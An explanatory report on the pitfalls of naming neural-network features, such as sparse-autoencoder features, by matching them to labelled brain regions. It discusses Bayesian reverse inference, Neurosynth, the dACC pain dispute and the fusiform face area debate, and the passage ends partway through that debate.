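# Reverse inference when neural network features are labelled by an external reference system

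## What it means to borrow a label for a model feature

Reverse inference is reasoning from activity observed inside a system back to the process behind it. The term comes from brain imaging. For example, a scan shows activity in a region that earlier experiments tied to fear, and the researcher concludes that the volunteer felt afraid. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now take a similar step. They find a component inside a model, match it to an item in an outside system that already has labels (a map of the brain, a database of annotations, a psychologist's list of traits) and give the component the item's name. Readers then take the name as an account of what the component does. Whether this is justified depends on several assumptions, including that the outside labels are right, which specialists may still dispute.

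### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes its input through layers of artificial neurons, or units. For a given input, each unit takes a numerical value called its activation. Interpretability researchers, who try to find out how trained networks produce their outputs, at first hoped to read networks one unit at a time. That mostly failed, for reasons that Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A single unit tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more things than it has units by giving each thing a direction in the space of activations instead of its own unit, provided that few of these things are present at once. In this report, a feature is such a direction, or some other learned component that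 researchers treat as one unit of meaning.

The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the SAE approximates it as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is the direction of one feature, each z is how active that feature is on the current input, and b is a constant. Training pushes down the squared difference between h and its reconstruction, together with a penalty for using too many features at once, so that on any one input nearly all the z values are zero. The rewriting loses something. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features whose reconstructions, put in place of GPT-4's own activations, made that model predict text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

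This procedure produces a numbered list of directions, and no step in it refers to what they mean. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the directions could satisfy the training objective equally well if no human could make sense of them.

### How a feature gets its name

Researchers most often name a feature by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages on which the feature is most active, and writing down what those passages share. A language model can also write these descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 features, with $5 spent on writing the descriptions and $45 on scoring them. To score a description, a language model uses it to predict where the feature will be active.

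A good score on a prediction test is limited evidence for a label. Šekrst and Geld note that such a test cannot distinguish a label for what the feature does from a label for something that merely occurs alongside it, and the second kind may fail when the data change. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which text collection the examples came from. Researchers can also find plausible interpretations for arbitrarily chosen directions.

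Some newer methods do not use the passages. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's direction into a language model they trained to describe it in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translate whole activations into English, though Anthropic warns that the explanations can be wrong.

The other approach is to intervene on the feature, either by removing or replacing its activity (ablation) or by adding its direction to the activations (steering). Šekrst and Geld retell a well-known case in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced a component that looked like "Texas" with one for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". This check does not rely on the label, since a wrong label would probably have led to a different answer. But it takes a lot of work for each prompt,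 and models have millions of features, so it is tempting to look for descriptions that somebody has already written.

### Brain maps as a source of names

The brain is the reference most often proposed. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity after a delay of seconds. The smallest volume it measures is a voxel. According to *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, an introduction from 2004, a voxel is about the size of a grain of rice and a brain contains some 150,000 of them. *The Brain from Within* notes that each voxel contains millions of neurons. Experimenters compare the signal in each voxel between two conditions, such as a task and rest, and look for regions where it differs. They also group areas into networks when their signals rise and fall together. An atlas is a map that divides the brain into such regions or networks and usually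 names them. *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results* (Kong, Spreng and colleagues, 2025) compares sixteen atlases, which contain between 7 and 25 networks each.

Some of the names are anatomical ("occipital") and others are functional ("salience", "executive control"). Only the functional names are worth borrowing, because we learn nothing about a language model by calling one of its features "occipital". They are also riskier. In *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature*, Uddin, Betzel and colleagues (2023) caution that functional names can suggest a closer link between a brain region and a function than the evidence supports.

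A reference system is any labelled system outside the model that researchers match the model's features to, and a borrowed label is a description they transfer to a feature from the item it matches. Toneva and Wehbe (2019) set out the idea early, in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*. They predicted volunteers' brain activity from the layers of four language models. Where a layer predicted a region well, they used what was already known about the region to draw conclusions about the layer. Others have since used features instead of whole layers. Guo (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, split two language models into 16,000 to 32,000 features per layer and tested whether features from five categories of meaning map onto distinct brain regions. Zhang, Tian and colleagues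 (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, fitted SAE features of models that take in video, sound and text to fMRI recordings, and pooled the predicted responses into seven standard brain networks.

### The label transfer argument

In the running example, which is invented, a team trains an SAE on a middle layer of a language model and gets 16,000 features. The team gives the model the same short stories that volunteers read in a scanner. Over the stories, the activity of feature 812 rises and falls with the signal from a patch of the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear. The team's atlas labels that patch "theory of mind", meaning the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend, so the team records feature 812 as the theory-of-mind feature.

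Written out, the reasoning is this:

1. The feature matches region R.
2. Region R performs function F.
3. What matches R in activity shares R's function.

So the feature performs F.

This is the label transfer argument. Its conclusion follows from its three premises if "performs F" means the same thing throughout, but the phrase has at least four readings. Suppose that in one of the stories, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and her brother moves them to a shelf while she is out.

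| "Performs F" as | What it would mean for feature 812 | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| responds to F-related input | It is more active on stories about beliefs than on comparable stories without them | Compare its activity on the two sets |
| carries information about F | Its activity differs according to whether Anna's belief about the keys is true or false | Try to read the answer off its activity |
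| is needed for F | Without it, the model gets wrong where Anna will look | Ablate it |
| computes F | The model uses it in getting from who saw what to where Anna will look | Trace what feeds it and what it changes, and alter both |

A feature's response to stories about beliefs is weak evidence that it represents beliefs. A feature that is active on every occurrence of the word "thinks" responds to such stories, but its activity may be the same whether a character's belief is true or false. The same problem arises with brain regions. The meta-analysis *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* lists the medial prefrontal cortex among the areas that false-belief stories activate, but also cites an experiment in which stories about a person's looks or bodily sensations engaged it just as much.

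Saying that a feature carries information is a stronger claim, but it still doesn't require the feature to have any effect. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish the information an internal state carries from how the rest of the system uses it. By the loosest standard they describe, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. They state explicitly that successfully decoding information from the activity cannot show that the system uses it.

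This gap can be measured in language models. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 SAE features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. The first measured how closely the words that activate the feature resemble the words its direction promotes, and the second measured how much amplifying the feature promotes those words. Few features scored high on both. Features in early layers mostly tracked the input, while those in late layers mostly drove the output. One early feature was strongly active on the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly had little effect, but amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The label "primary" is therefore a fair description of what activates the feature, but a poor guide to how the feature affects the text.

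Ablation can show that a model needs a feature for a task, but it doesn't show what the feature computes either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip in an early video game console. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Among the rest were some whose loss stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game required and the others did not, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" even if Donkey Kong is the only game that fails without it. Similarly, if feature 812 helped the model follow pronouns, ablating it could well ruin the answer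 about Anna, along with many others.

Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that removing a feature the model ordinarily uses may have little effect if the model has a backup route. The survey also describes a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a previously dormant pathway, so the successful intervention pointed to the wrong mechanism.

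Strictly speaking, a feature doesn't compute anything. Sharkey and colleagues point out that directions in activation space are what the network's mechanisms act on, not the mechanisms themselves. "Feature 812 computes what Anna believes" can only be shorthand for saying that the feature is a working variable in a computation that the network's weights carry out, and showing this requires finding that computation.

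### How each premise can fail by itself

Premise 1 can fail by chance. If the team searched all 16,000 features for a match to this one region, using a threshold that an unrelated feature passes one time in a thousand, about 16 features would pass even if none were related to the region. Feature 812 may be one of them. Its label would then be worthless, even if the atlas were right about the region and the principle in premise 3 were sound. Repeating the test with new stories and new volunteers would expose a chance match fairly quickly. If the match holds up, its meaning depends on the encoding model, the regression that predicts brain responses from a model's activations.

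Even if the feature matches the brain region well, its label can be wrong because the atlas is wrong. The right temporoparietal junction also responds when people redirect their attention to something unexpected, and *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind* describes a continuing debate over whether the region is selective for thinking about minds. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) argued in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* that two neighbouring areas do the two jobs. If the team's patch is actually the attention area, feature 812 might share its function and still have the wrong name. The attention area could respond to stories about false beliefs because they tend to contain a surprise, such as Anna's keys not being where she left them. The question of how probable a mental process is, given activity in a region, has a definite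 mathematical form, and brain imaging researchers worked on it well before SAEs existed.

Premise 3 differs from the others because it is a general principle, which no scan measures. Even if the match is real, holds up in new stories of the same kind, and the region does handle beliefs, feature 812 could be tracking grammar. English reports beliefs with an embedded clause, as in "Anna thinks *that the keys are in the drawer*." In these stories, such clauses appear where beliefs do, so a feature that tracked the clause would still match the region. A sentence such as "The recipe requires that the dough rest overnight" would separate the two, since it has an embedded clause but doesn't describe anyone's mental state.

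A defender of the argument could answer that a proper match should hold over every kind of input, including recipes. This makes premise 3 more believable but premise 1 much harder to establish. The argument still has a gap, because two things can match in their activity on every input and differ in the causes and effects of that activity. A car's speedometer, for example, tracks the wheels at every speed but doesn't move the car. On the two stronger readings of "performs F", whether something performs F depends entirely on those causes and effects.

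Toneva and Wehbe anticipated part of this problem and warned their readers against reverse inference. They interpreted a match only if the region's function was well studied in a task like theirs, or if the network layer and a specific process accounted for an overlapping part of the region's response within the same experiment. The first condition supports premise 2. The second gives some support to premise 3 because it ties the match to the process as well as the region, though a match driven by embedded clauses could meet it as easily as one driven by beliefs.

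Even if all three premises are true on some reading, the argument fails if the conclusion uses a different one. fMRI mostly shows that a region responds more in one condition than in another. If "performs theory of mind" means only that in premise 2, it can mean no more in the conclusion, so the entry for feature 812 doesn't establish that the model works out other people's beliefs. The argument is safer on this weaker reading, but then the team hardly needed brain data, because it could have run stories with and without beliefs through the model and looked at feature 812 directly.

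## Reverse inference in brain imaging and its probability

Premise 2 of the label transfer argument is that region R performs function F. The evidence for it mostly comes from forward inference, which is reasoning from a known mental process to the brain activity it produces. A region is named after a process once enough experiments have found that tasks using the process raise the region's signal. Those experiments establish that the process tends to activate the region. Anyone who uses the name to interpret new activity needs the converse, that activity in the region tends to mean the process is under way. The converse can be false even if every original experiment was sound.

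In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack's paper *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* described an "epidemic" of this mistake in the discussion sections of imaging papers. One of his examples is an experiment that scanned people while they punished partners who had cheated them in an economic game. The experimenters found activity in the dorsal striatum, a deep brain structure that earlier work had tied to reward, and concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum of rats suckling pups than in that of rats receiving cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

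Taken as a deduction, reverse inference is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes the grass wet, but wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because a sprinkler could have wet it. The deduction would work only if the region were active when the process was engaged and at no other time. Wet grass is still some evidence of rain, so Poldrack asked how much evidence activity in a brain region provides, which is a question about probability.

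### Bayes' rule

Write F for "the process is engaged" and A for "the region is active". There are two ways to write the probability that both are true: P(A | F) × P(F), and P(F | A) × P(A), where the vertical bar means "given". Setting them equal and dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' rule:

P(F | A) = P(A | F) × P(F) / P(A)

The region can be active with the process or without it, so the denominator has two parts:

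P(A) = P(A | F) × P(F) + P(A | not F) × P(not F)

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of F after seeing the activity = [P(A | F) / P(A | not F)] × odds of F before

The ratio in brackets is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the activity is when the process is engaged than when it isn't. Forward inference gives only the numerator. Calzavarini and Cevolani's *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* quotes an illustration from the psychologist Tal Yarkoni. Suppose that difficult working-memory tasks activate the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex 80% of the time. If recognizing faces, feeling pain and many other things also activate it about 80% of the time, the Bayes factor is about 1, and activity there is almost no evidence of working memory. An atlas could still label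 the region "working memory" and cite many experiments in support.

Reverse inference also depends on the prior, the probability, before anyone looks at the scan, that the process was engaged. Poldrack points out that the prior depends on the task. It is high when the task was designed to engage the process, but then the scan isn't needed to find out whether it did. People mostly use reverse inference to explain unexpected activity in tasks that did not manipulate the process directly, where the prior is lower.

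### Broca's area in the BrainMap database

To put numbers into the formula, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database in which curators record where each experiment found brain activity and what kind of mental process it studied. In September 2005 it held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He tested one of the oldest labels in neuroscience, which associates Broca's area in the left frontal lobe with language. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in that area and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

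| | Language comparisons | All other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The cube was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). The ratio of these rates is a Bayes factor of about 2.3. The probability of language given this activity also depends on its prior probability, which can differ between studies. If language and no language were equally likely beforehand, the odds rise from 1 to 2.3, which is a probability of 0.69. With a prior of 0.1, the odds rise from 1/9 to about 1/4, and the probability is only 0.20.

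As a cruder check, the table shows that 45% of the 365 comparisons that activated the cube were about language. This agrees with the formula, because language comparisons made up 27% of the database, and a prior of 0.27 with a Bayes factor of 2.3 gives a posterior of about 0.45.

By a convention that Poldrack attributes to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor of 1 to 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. Activation in Broca's area is therefore weak evidence of language processing. Pessoa (2014) notes in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* that this should have been one of the easier cases, because the region has long been linked to language.

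The Bayes factor also depends on the size of the region. When Poldrack repeated the count with a 4 mm cube around the same point, it rose to 4.5, and with a 40 mm cube it fell to 1.7. The region commonly called Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so many ordinary reverse inferences probably start from a region too large to be selective. The problem should be worse for an atlas that divides the brain into seven networks and averages the signal over each. Poldrack hoped that sets of regions would be more selective than single ones, but he meant the joint pattern across them, which is lost in an average.

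Poldrack's counts depend on how BrainMap's curators coded the experiments. The categories were broad ("attention", "memory", "language"), and he doubted that they matched the mind's actual divisions. In a comparison coded as "attention", people may well have silently named what they saw. If so, some of the 199 belong in the other column and the true Bayes factor is higher, but we can't tell from the table. Poldrack thought that powerful reverse inference would require a detailed and agreed list of mental processes, which he called a cognitive ontology.

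Pessoa doubts that better lists would be enough. One region takes part in many functions, and one function draws on many regions, so he thinks single regions are the wrong unit to attach functions to. A possible reply, which he credits to Price and Friston, is to make the label more abstract. For example, a patch at the base of the left temporal lobe responds to written words, the structure of animals and other things, and "sensorimotor integration" might cover them all. The region is then more selective for its label, but we learn less from a broader label. Pessoa observes that at the limit every region could be labelled "cognitive function".

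### Neurosynth and its fixed prior

Poldrack searched BrainMap for one region and one process. Neurosynth, a free online platform that Yarkoni, Poldrack and others introduced in 2011, does something similar for every voxel and more than a thousand terms. Its software downloads published imaging articles and extracts the coordinates of reported activity and the words that occur more than once per thousand words. For each voxel and term, it sorts the studies into the same four cells as in the table above, by whether they use the term and whether they report activity there. According to *AuthorSynth*, a project that reused the data, a chi-square test then removes voxels where term and activity seem unrelated. By December 2022 the platform covered 14,371 studies, 507,891 activations and 1,334 terms, as reported in *Heart failure decouples the precuneus in interaction with social cognition*.

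Researchers still use it to label brain maps. *Multi-modal brain data exploration software for imaging transcriptomics*, a 2026 review, describes the platform's decoder, which takes an uploaded brain map and returns the terms whose maps resemble it. The uploaded map needn't come from fMRI. A map of how well a model's feature predicts each voxel would probably work too, and the returned terms would be borrowed labels for that feature.

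Neurosynth's posterior probabilities assume a prior of 0.5 for every term. In *Still not selective*, Yarkoni explains why he and his colleagues chose this value. "Memory" occurs in about 16% of the studies and "pain" in about 3.5%. If these frequencies were the priors, common terms would have higher posterior probabilities than rare ones almost regardless of the brain activity. There is also no reason to think that the frequencies reflect how often people remember things or are in pain outside the scanner. A uniform prior makes the terms comparable, but it treats them as equally common when they are not.

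Using a fixed prior of 50% instead of each term's actual frequency changes the probabilities greatly. Suppose that activity at some voxel has a Bayes factor of 3 for both "pain" and "memory". With the fixed prior, both terms get a probability of 75%. With the actual frequencies, "memory" gets 36% and "pain" gets 10%. In Yarkoni's maps for "pain", the probabilities range from about 70% to 90% with the fixed prior, but peak at 15 to 20% with the actual frequency.

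The terms also reflect only word frequency, so a study counts as a "pain" study if the word "pain" appears often enough in the article, regardless of whether the volunteers felt any. Calzavarini and Cevolani add that the software cannot separate different kinds of memory or reliably distinguish a rise in activity from a fall. It doesn't match coordinates to particular words either, so if an article about both fear and attention reports twenty locations, all twenty count towards both terms.

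### The dispute over pain and the dorsal anterior cingulate

In 2015 two psychologists used Neurosynth to try to settle what the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) does, and the argument that followed was about these same points. The dACC is a much-studied strip of cortex on the inner face of each hemisphere, just above the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Researchers had linked it to pain, conflict between competing responses, executive control and salience (how much something stands out), among other things.

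Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, argued that these claims all rested on forward inference, and that reverse inference would show which was right. Using 10,903 studies, they first confirmed that terms from all four areas were associated with activity in the dACC. For the reverse inference, they picked eight evenly spaced points along the region and looked up how strongly activity at each was associated with "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience". "Pain" passed their statistical threshold at seven of the eight points, "conflict" at one, and the other two terms at none. The highest Z-score for pain, a measure of how unlikely the result would be if there were no association, was 11.98, similar to the 10.41 for "memory" in the hippocampus, a link that hardly anyone disputes.

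They also found that much of the literature may have mislocated the dACC. They used Neurosynth to map where studies that use the term "dACC" report activity, and the peak lay outside the dACC, in a neighbouring motor area. For other anatomical terms they tried, such as "amygdala" and "hippocampus", the peak lay in the named region. Some findings attributed to the dACC therefore probably belong to the motor area, and anyone who takes a label from the literature by region name would include those findings too.

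Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected within days, first in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* and then at greater length in *Still not selective*. His main complaint is that a Z-score measures how sure we can be that an association exists, and with ten thousand studies we can be very sure of a weak one. It doesn't measure how probable pain is when the dACC is active. When he calculated that probability using the real frequency of the term, it was 10% or less in most of the region. "Working memory" and "reward" had about the same probability. "Motor", which occurs in about 18% of the studies, was much more probable than "pain" throughout the dACC, even though its Z-scores there were mostly lower.

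Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that they had meant "selective" in a weak sense, meaning that pain activates the dACC more reliably than the other terms they compared. They had also warned in the original article that a posterior of 0.82 does not mean an 82% chance, because the prior was fixed. Both points are fair, but the article's title includes neither qualification. Yarkoni thought the weak sense was too far from the ordinary meaning of "selective".

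In *Pain in the ACC?*, a reply co-written with Poldrack, Yarkoni and others, Wager and Atlas checked the claim without relying on word counts. They took one of the seven points found to be selective for pain, located 647 studies in the database that reported activity within 8 mm of it, and read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 to identify their topics. Only 12% were about pain, while half were about cognition and 20% about social or emotional processes. A later review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, reports that 19% were about attention, 12% each about memory and emotion, and 8% about language. Anyone who labelled these studies "pain" because the point was active would have been wrong about seven times in eight. Wager and colleagues add that, in recordings from individual cells in the region, only a small minority respond to pain, and they reject the idea that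 one or two words could describe what some 550 million neurons do.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. If 12% of the studies near this point are about pain, and only 3.5% of all studies use the word, then activity there makes pain about three times as probable as before. This comparison is rough because one figure comes from reading abstracts and the other from counting words. Calzavarini and Cevolani describe the general case, in which evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis a good deal but still leaves it low. Lieberman and Eisenberger have a reasonable case that activity in the dACC counts in favour of pain. But the critics are right that the region should not be labelled "pain", because people who see the label on an atlas will take it to mean that pain is occurring when the region is active.

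### Defences of reverse inference

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think the sceptics' test is unfair. Calzavarini and Cevolani report that Florian Hutzler, and separately Del Pinal and Nathan, proposed calculating every probability within the task that the experimenter used. BrainMap mixes thousands of tasks, but researchers interpreting a scan know what the volunteer was doing. In an invented example, a region is active in 40% of all comparisons that involve reward and 20% of those that don't, which gives a Bayes factor of 2. In a card-guessing game where winning and losing trials look the same and need the same button press, most of the other things that activate the region are absent, so it might be active in 40% of trials with reward and 4% without. The Bayes factor for the same region would then be 10.

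This is a good response to Poldrack's figures, from which we can learn little about any particular experiment. It requires data from the same task in which the process is known to be absent, and often there are none. It also limits where the conclusion applies, because a region that reliably indicates reward in a card game may indicate something else in a conversation. This limit matters for model features because a team that matches features to brain regions while a model reads short stories will want the labels to hold when the model writes code or answers a customer.

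Edouard Machery, in Calzavarini and Cevolani's summary, defends reverse inference by dropping the priors. Nobody knows before the scan how probable it is that a given process is engaged, so researchers should stop trying to calculate that probability afterwards and ask instead which of two hypotheses makes the activity more likely. In Poldrack's data, the activity was 2.3 times as likely with language as without it, and this ratio doesn't depend on the prior. The comparison shows which hypothesis the evidence favours, but that isn't enough to decide which to believe. The result also depends on which hypotheses researchers compare. If feature 812 matches a patch of cortex that deals with surprise, the evidence may easily favour "theory of mind" over "arithmetic" and "colour" even though "theory of mind" is the wrong label.

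Calzavarini and Cevolani treat reverse inference as abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from a surprising fact to something that would explain it. They separate two uses of it. In strong reverse inference, researchers accept a hypothesis because it explains the activity better than the alternatives do. Their main example is Lieberman and Eisenberger's article, which Yarkoni criticized for considering too few rival hypotheses. Calzavarini and Cevolani note that this criticism matches an old objection to this kind of reasoning, that the best explanation on offer may be the "best of a bad lot", but they find Yarkoni too pessimistic about the strong use. They regard the question of how to compare competing explanations as unfinished work. Some researchers use the posterior probability and others use the Bayes factor, and the two can rank the same hypotheses differently.

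In weak reverse inference, brain activity only suggests a hypothesis to be tested. Xenophontos and colleagues (2020) used it in a way much like feature labelling. They studied 301 people born with an atypical number of sex chromosomes and mapped where their cortex was thicker or thinner than usual. They then compared this map with Neurosynth's maps for 50 topics and kept every topic with a correlation of at least 0.1 in either direction. Thicker areas correlated with topics involving emotion, pain and inhibition, and thinner areas with vision, movement, arithmetic and attention. A correlation of 0.1 means that two maps share about 1% of their variation, which would be a very poor basis for saying what a region does. But the researchers presented the result as a lead for further imaging studies, and a loose threshold does little harm for that purpose.

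Poldrack had come to a similar view by 2011. In a passage that Calzavarini and Cevolani quote, he wrote that reverse inference can be very useful for generating new hypotheses, especially if it starts from real data instead of an informal reading of the literature. On this view, a researcher can reasonably call feature 812 a theory-of-mind feature in a notebook, as a reason to test it on stories with and without beliefs. The name becomes a problem when someone adds it to a catalogue of features without running the test.

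The original 2006 article also suggests adding evidence of a different kind. Greene and colleagues had inferred from brain activity that some moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save several others, engage emotion. They also measured how long people took to answer. In the dilemmas presumed to be emotional, people who approved of the action took longer than people who rejected it, and in the other dilemmas the pattern was reversed. The researchers read this as a sign of emotional conflict. If two pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, their Bayes factors multiply, so two weak ones of 2.3 would make a moderate one of about 5.3.

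### Decoding the whole brain

A more ambitious remedy is to use a decoder instead of relying on single regions. A decoder is a classifier, usually a simple statistical model, that learns to predict what volunteers were doing from the pattern of activity across many voxels. The combination of a dozen regions might be selective for pain even if no single region is.

Reverse inference has worked fairly well for pain. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* tested a trained pattern called the neurologic pain signature on 18 studies with 15 people each. Volunteers were in pain in six of the studies and did tasks involving negative emotion or cognitive control in the other twelve. The signature identified 73% of the pain cases and wrongly flagged 8% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of about 9. This is at the top of the moderate range and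 far higher than the Bayes factor for inferring language from activity in Broca's area. The probability of pain after a positive result still depends on the prior, and is 90% with a prior of 50% but 25% with a prior of 3.5%.

Varoquaux, Schwartz, Poldrack and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, tried to do this for many mental processes at once. They collected brain maps from 30 studies, with 837 volunteers and 196 experimental conditions, tagged each condition with terms from a standard vocabulary, and trained classifiers to predict the tags. To check that the classifiers had learned the concepts and not the quirks of particular experiments, they repeatedly left three studies out of the training and tested on those. The classifiers could identify terms in tasks that were not in their training data. This is probably the best evidence that reverse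 inference can work across tasks.

However, nearly all of the terms in the vocabulary describe what volunteers saw, heard or did (faces, places, digits, voices, left hand, right foot). The 30 studies overlapped too little in higher-level cognition to support many terms beyond "language" and "calculation". The vocabulary lacks labels like "theory of mind" or "deception", which would be the interesting ones to borrow for a language model.

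The article also describes a problem that applies to any label, which is that what a classifier learns depends on the examples it has to reject. Suppose that a classifier learns to tell right-hand tasks from everything else in the database. Most of the other tasks don't involve hands, so the classifier can do well by detecting hands in general, and it will then mistake left-hand tasks for right-hand ones. Varoquaux and colleagues dealt with this by adding classifiers that compare closely related terms directly, such as left hand against right hand or faces against places. A neural network feature labelled by comparing stories about beliefs with unrelated text could be mislabelled in the same way.

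Even an accurate decoder does not show what the brain regions it relies on are doing. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf distinguishes two aims that decoding studies often conflate. In predictive reverse inference, brain activity is a reliable sign of a mental process, as a fever is a sign of infection. In functional reverse inference, the activity is supposed to help carry out the process. Decoders are good at predictive inference, and researchers then use them to support functional claims. Weiskopf cites a study that could decode reinforcement (whether an outcome was rewarding) from 30% of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of the brain. It is unlikely that all these divisions have the function of processing rewards. More likely, information about a reward reaches most of the brain, and a sensitive classifier can detect it almost anywhere.

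Another of his objections concerns the weights, which determine how much each voxel contributes to the prediction. Researchers often display them as a map of the responsible regions, but the map changes with the classifier's settings, and the most accurate settings can produce maps that make little biological sense. A region can also have a large weight without being involved in the process. Varoquaux and colleagues describe a visual memory task in which volunteers answer by pressing a button. The movement contaminates the visual signal, so a classifier can improve its predictions by using motor regions to subtract the contamination. Those regions then appear on the map for vision. The team therefore kept only voxels that also responded to the process in an ordinary forward analysis.

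Weiskopf's most important objection is that classifiers don't identify causes. They can predict a process just as well from its effects as from its causes, and training them doesn't involve intervening on the brain to see what changes.

J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein (2019) argue against the same inference in *Decoding the Brain*. They call it the decoder's dictum, the claim that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They think the dictum is false because a classifier will use any difference that helps it, including differences that the rest of the brain cannot or does not use. Restricting the classifier to simple linear methods doesn't help much, since the brain may not use even information that is easy to extract. They recommend checking decoded patterns against behaviour.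 For example, if a region's activity separates two kinds of picture, and volunteers are slower or make more mistakes on the pictures it separates badly, that is some reason to think the brain relies on that activity to tell the two kinds apart.

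## The dispute over face-selective and other category-selective regions

The fusiform face area (FFA) is a patch of visual cortex on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to most other things people look at. It is one of several category-selective regions, which each respond most to one class of stimulus, such as faces, bodies, scenes, tools or written words. Neuroscientists have studied the FFA since 1997 and still disagree about what it does, even though its label should be among the safest in the brain to borrow, because the name is a plain noun and the effect behind it is easy to reproduce. The dispute over pain and the dACC was about how much activity in a region reveals about a mental process. In the FFA dispute, both sides accept most of the same measurements but disagree about the function behind them, and premise 2 of the label transfer argument is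 a claim about that function.

### How the region got its name

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and at assorted common objects. In 12 of them, part of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge along the bottom of the temporal lobe, was significantly more active for faces. Its exact position varies from person to person, so the team used the contrast between faces and objects to locate the area in each brain, then measured its activity in new tests. Researchers call a contrast used in this way a functional localizer.

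In five people, the area responded more to two-tone images of faces than to scrambled versions, and more to photographs of faces than of houses. In another five, it responded more to faces with the hair concealed than to hands, including when volunteers had to match each picture with the one before. If the area responded to anything human, hands should have activated it about as much as faces did. If it only reflected attention, or the effort of telling similar things apart, the matching task should have removed the difference. Kanwisher and colleagues concluded that the region is selectively involved in perceiving faces.

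The original contrast shows that the region's average response to the faces presented was higher than its average response to the objects presented. It doesn't show how the region responds to other stimuli, or what it does with a face, such as detecting it, identifying it or reading its expression. It also doesn't show that the region responds mainly to faces. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity in artificial networks*, point out that the usual test is passed both by a voxel that responds only to faces and by one that responds to everything and slightly more to faces.

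The region's discoverers acknowledged this problem in their 1997 abstract, which mentions the ambiguity of any study that compares only two or three conditions and offers repeated tests in the same region as the solution. In their review *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher and Yovel (2006) also accept that a strong claim of selectivity predicts that nothing else will ever produce as large a response as a face. Nobody can test every possible stimulus, so someone may yet find one that produces a larger response than faces in a supposed face region.

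### Faces or expertise

Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues proposed the expertise hypothesis, which holds that the FFA tells apart the members of any category that share a basic layout, provided that the viewer has had a lot of practice with the category. On this view, faces activate the FFA most because everyone has practised recognising individual faces all their lives, whereas people usually recognise a mug only as a mug, not as a particular one.

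Gauthier's group trained volunteers to recognize greebles, a family of invented objects, and reported that the FFA's response to upright greebles relative to upside-down ones rose with training. In 2000 they scanned 11 people with long experience identifying cars and 8 with long experience identifying birds. The right FFA responded relatively more to cars in the car experts and to birds in the bird experts. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists similar findings for chess and for Digimon cartoon characters.

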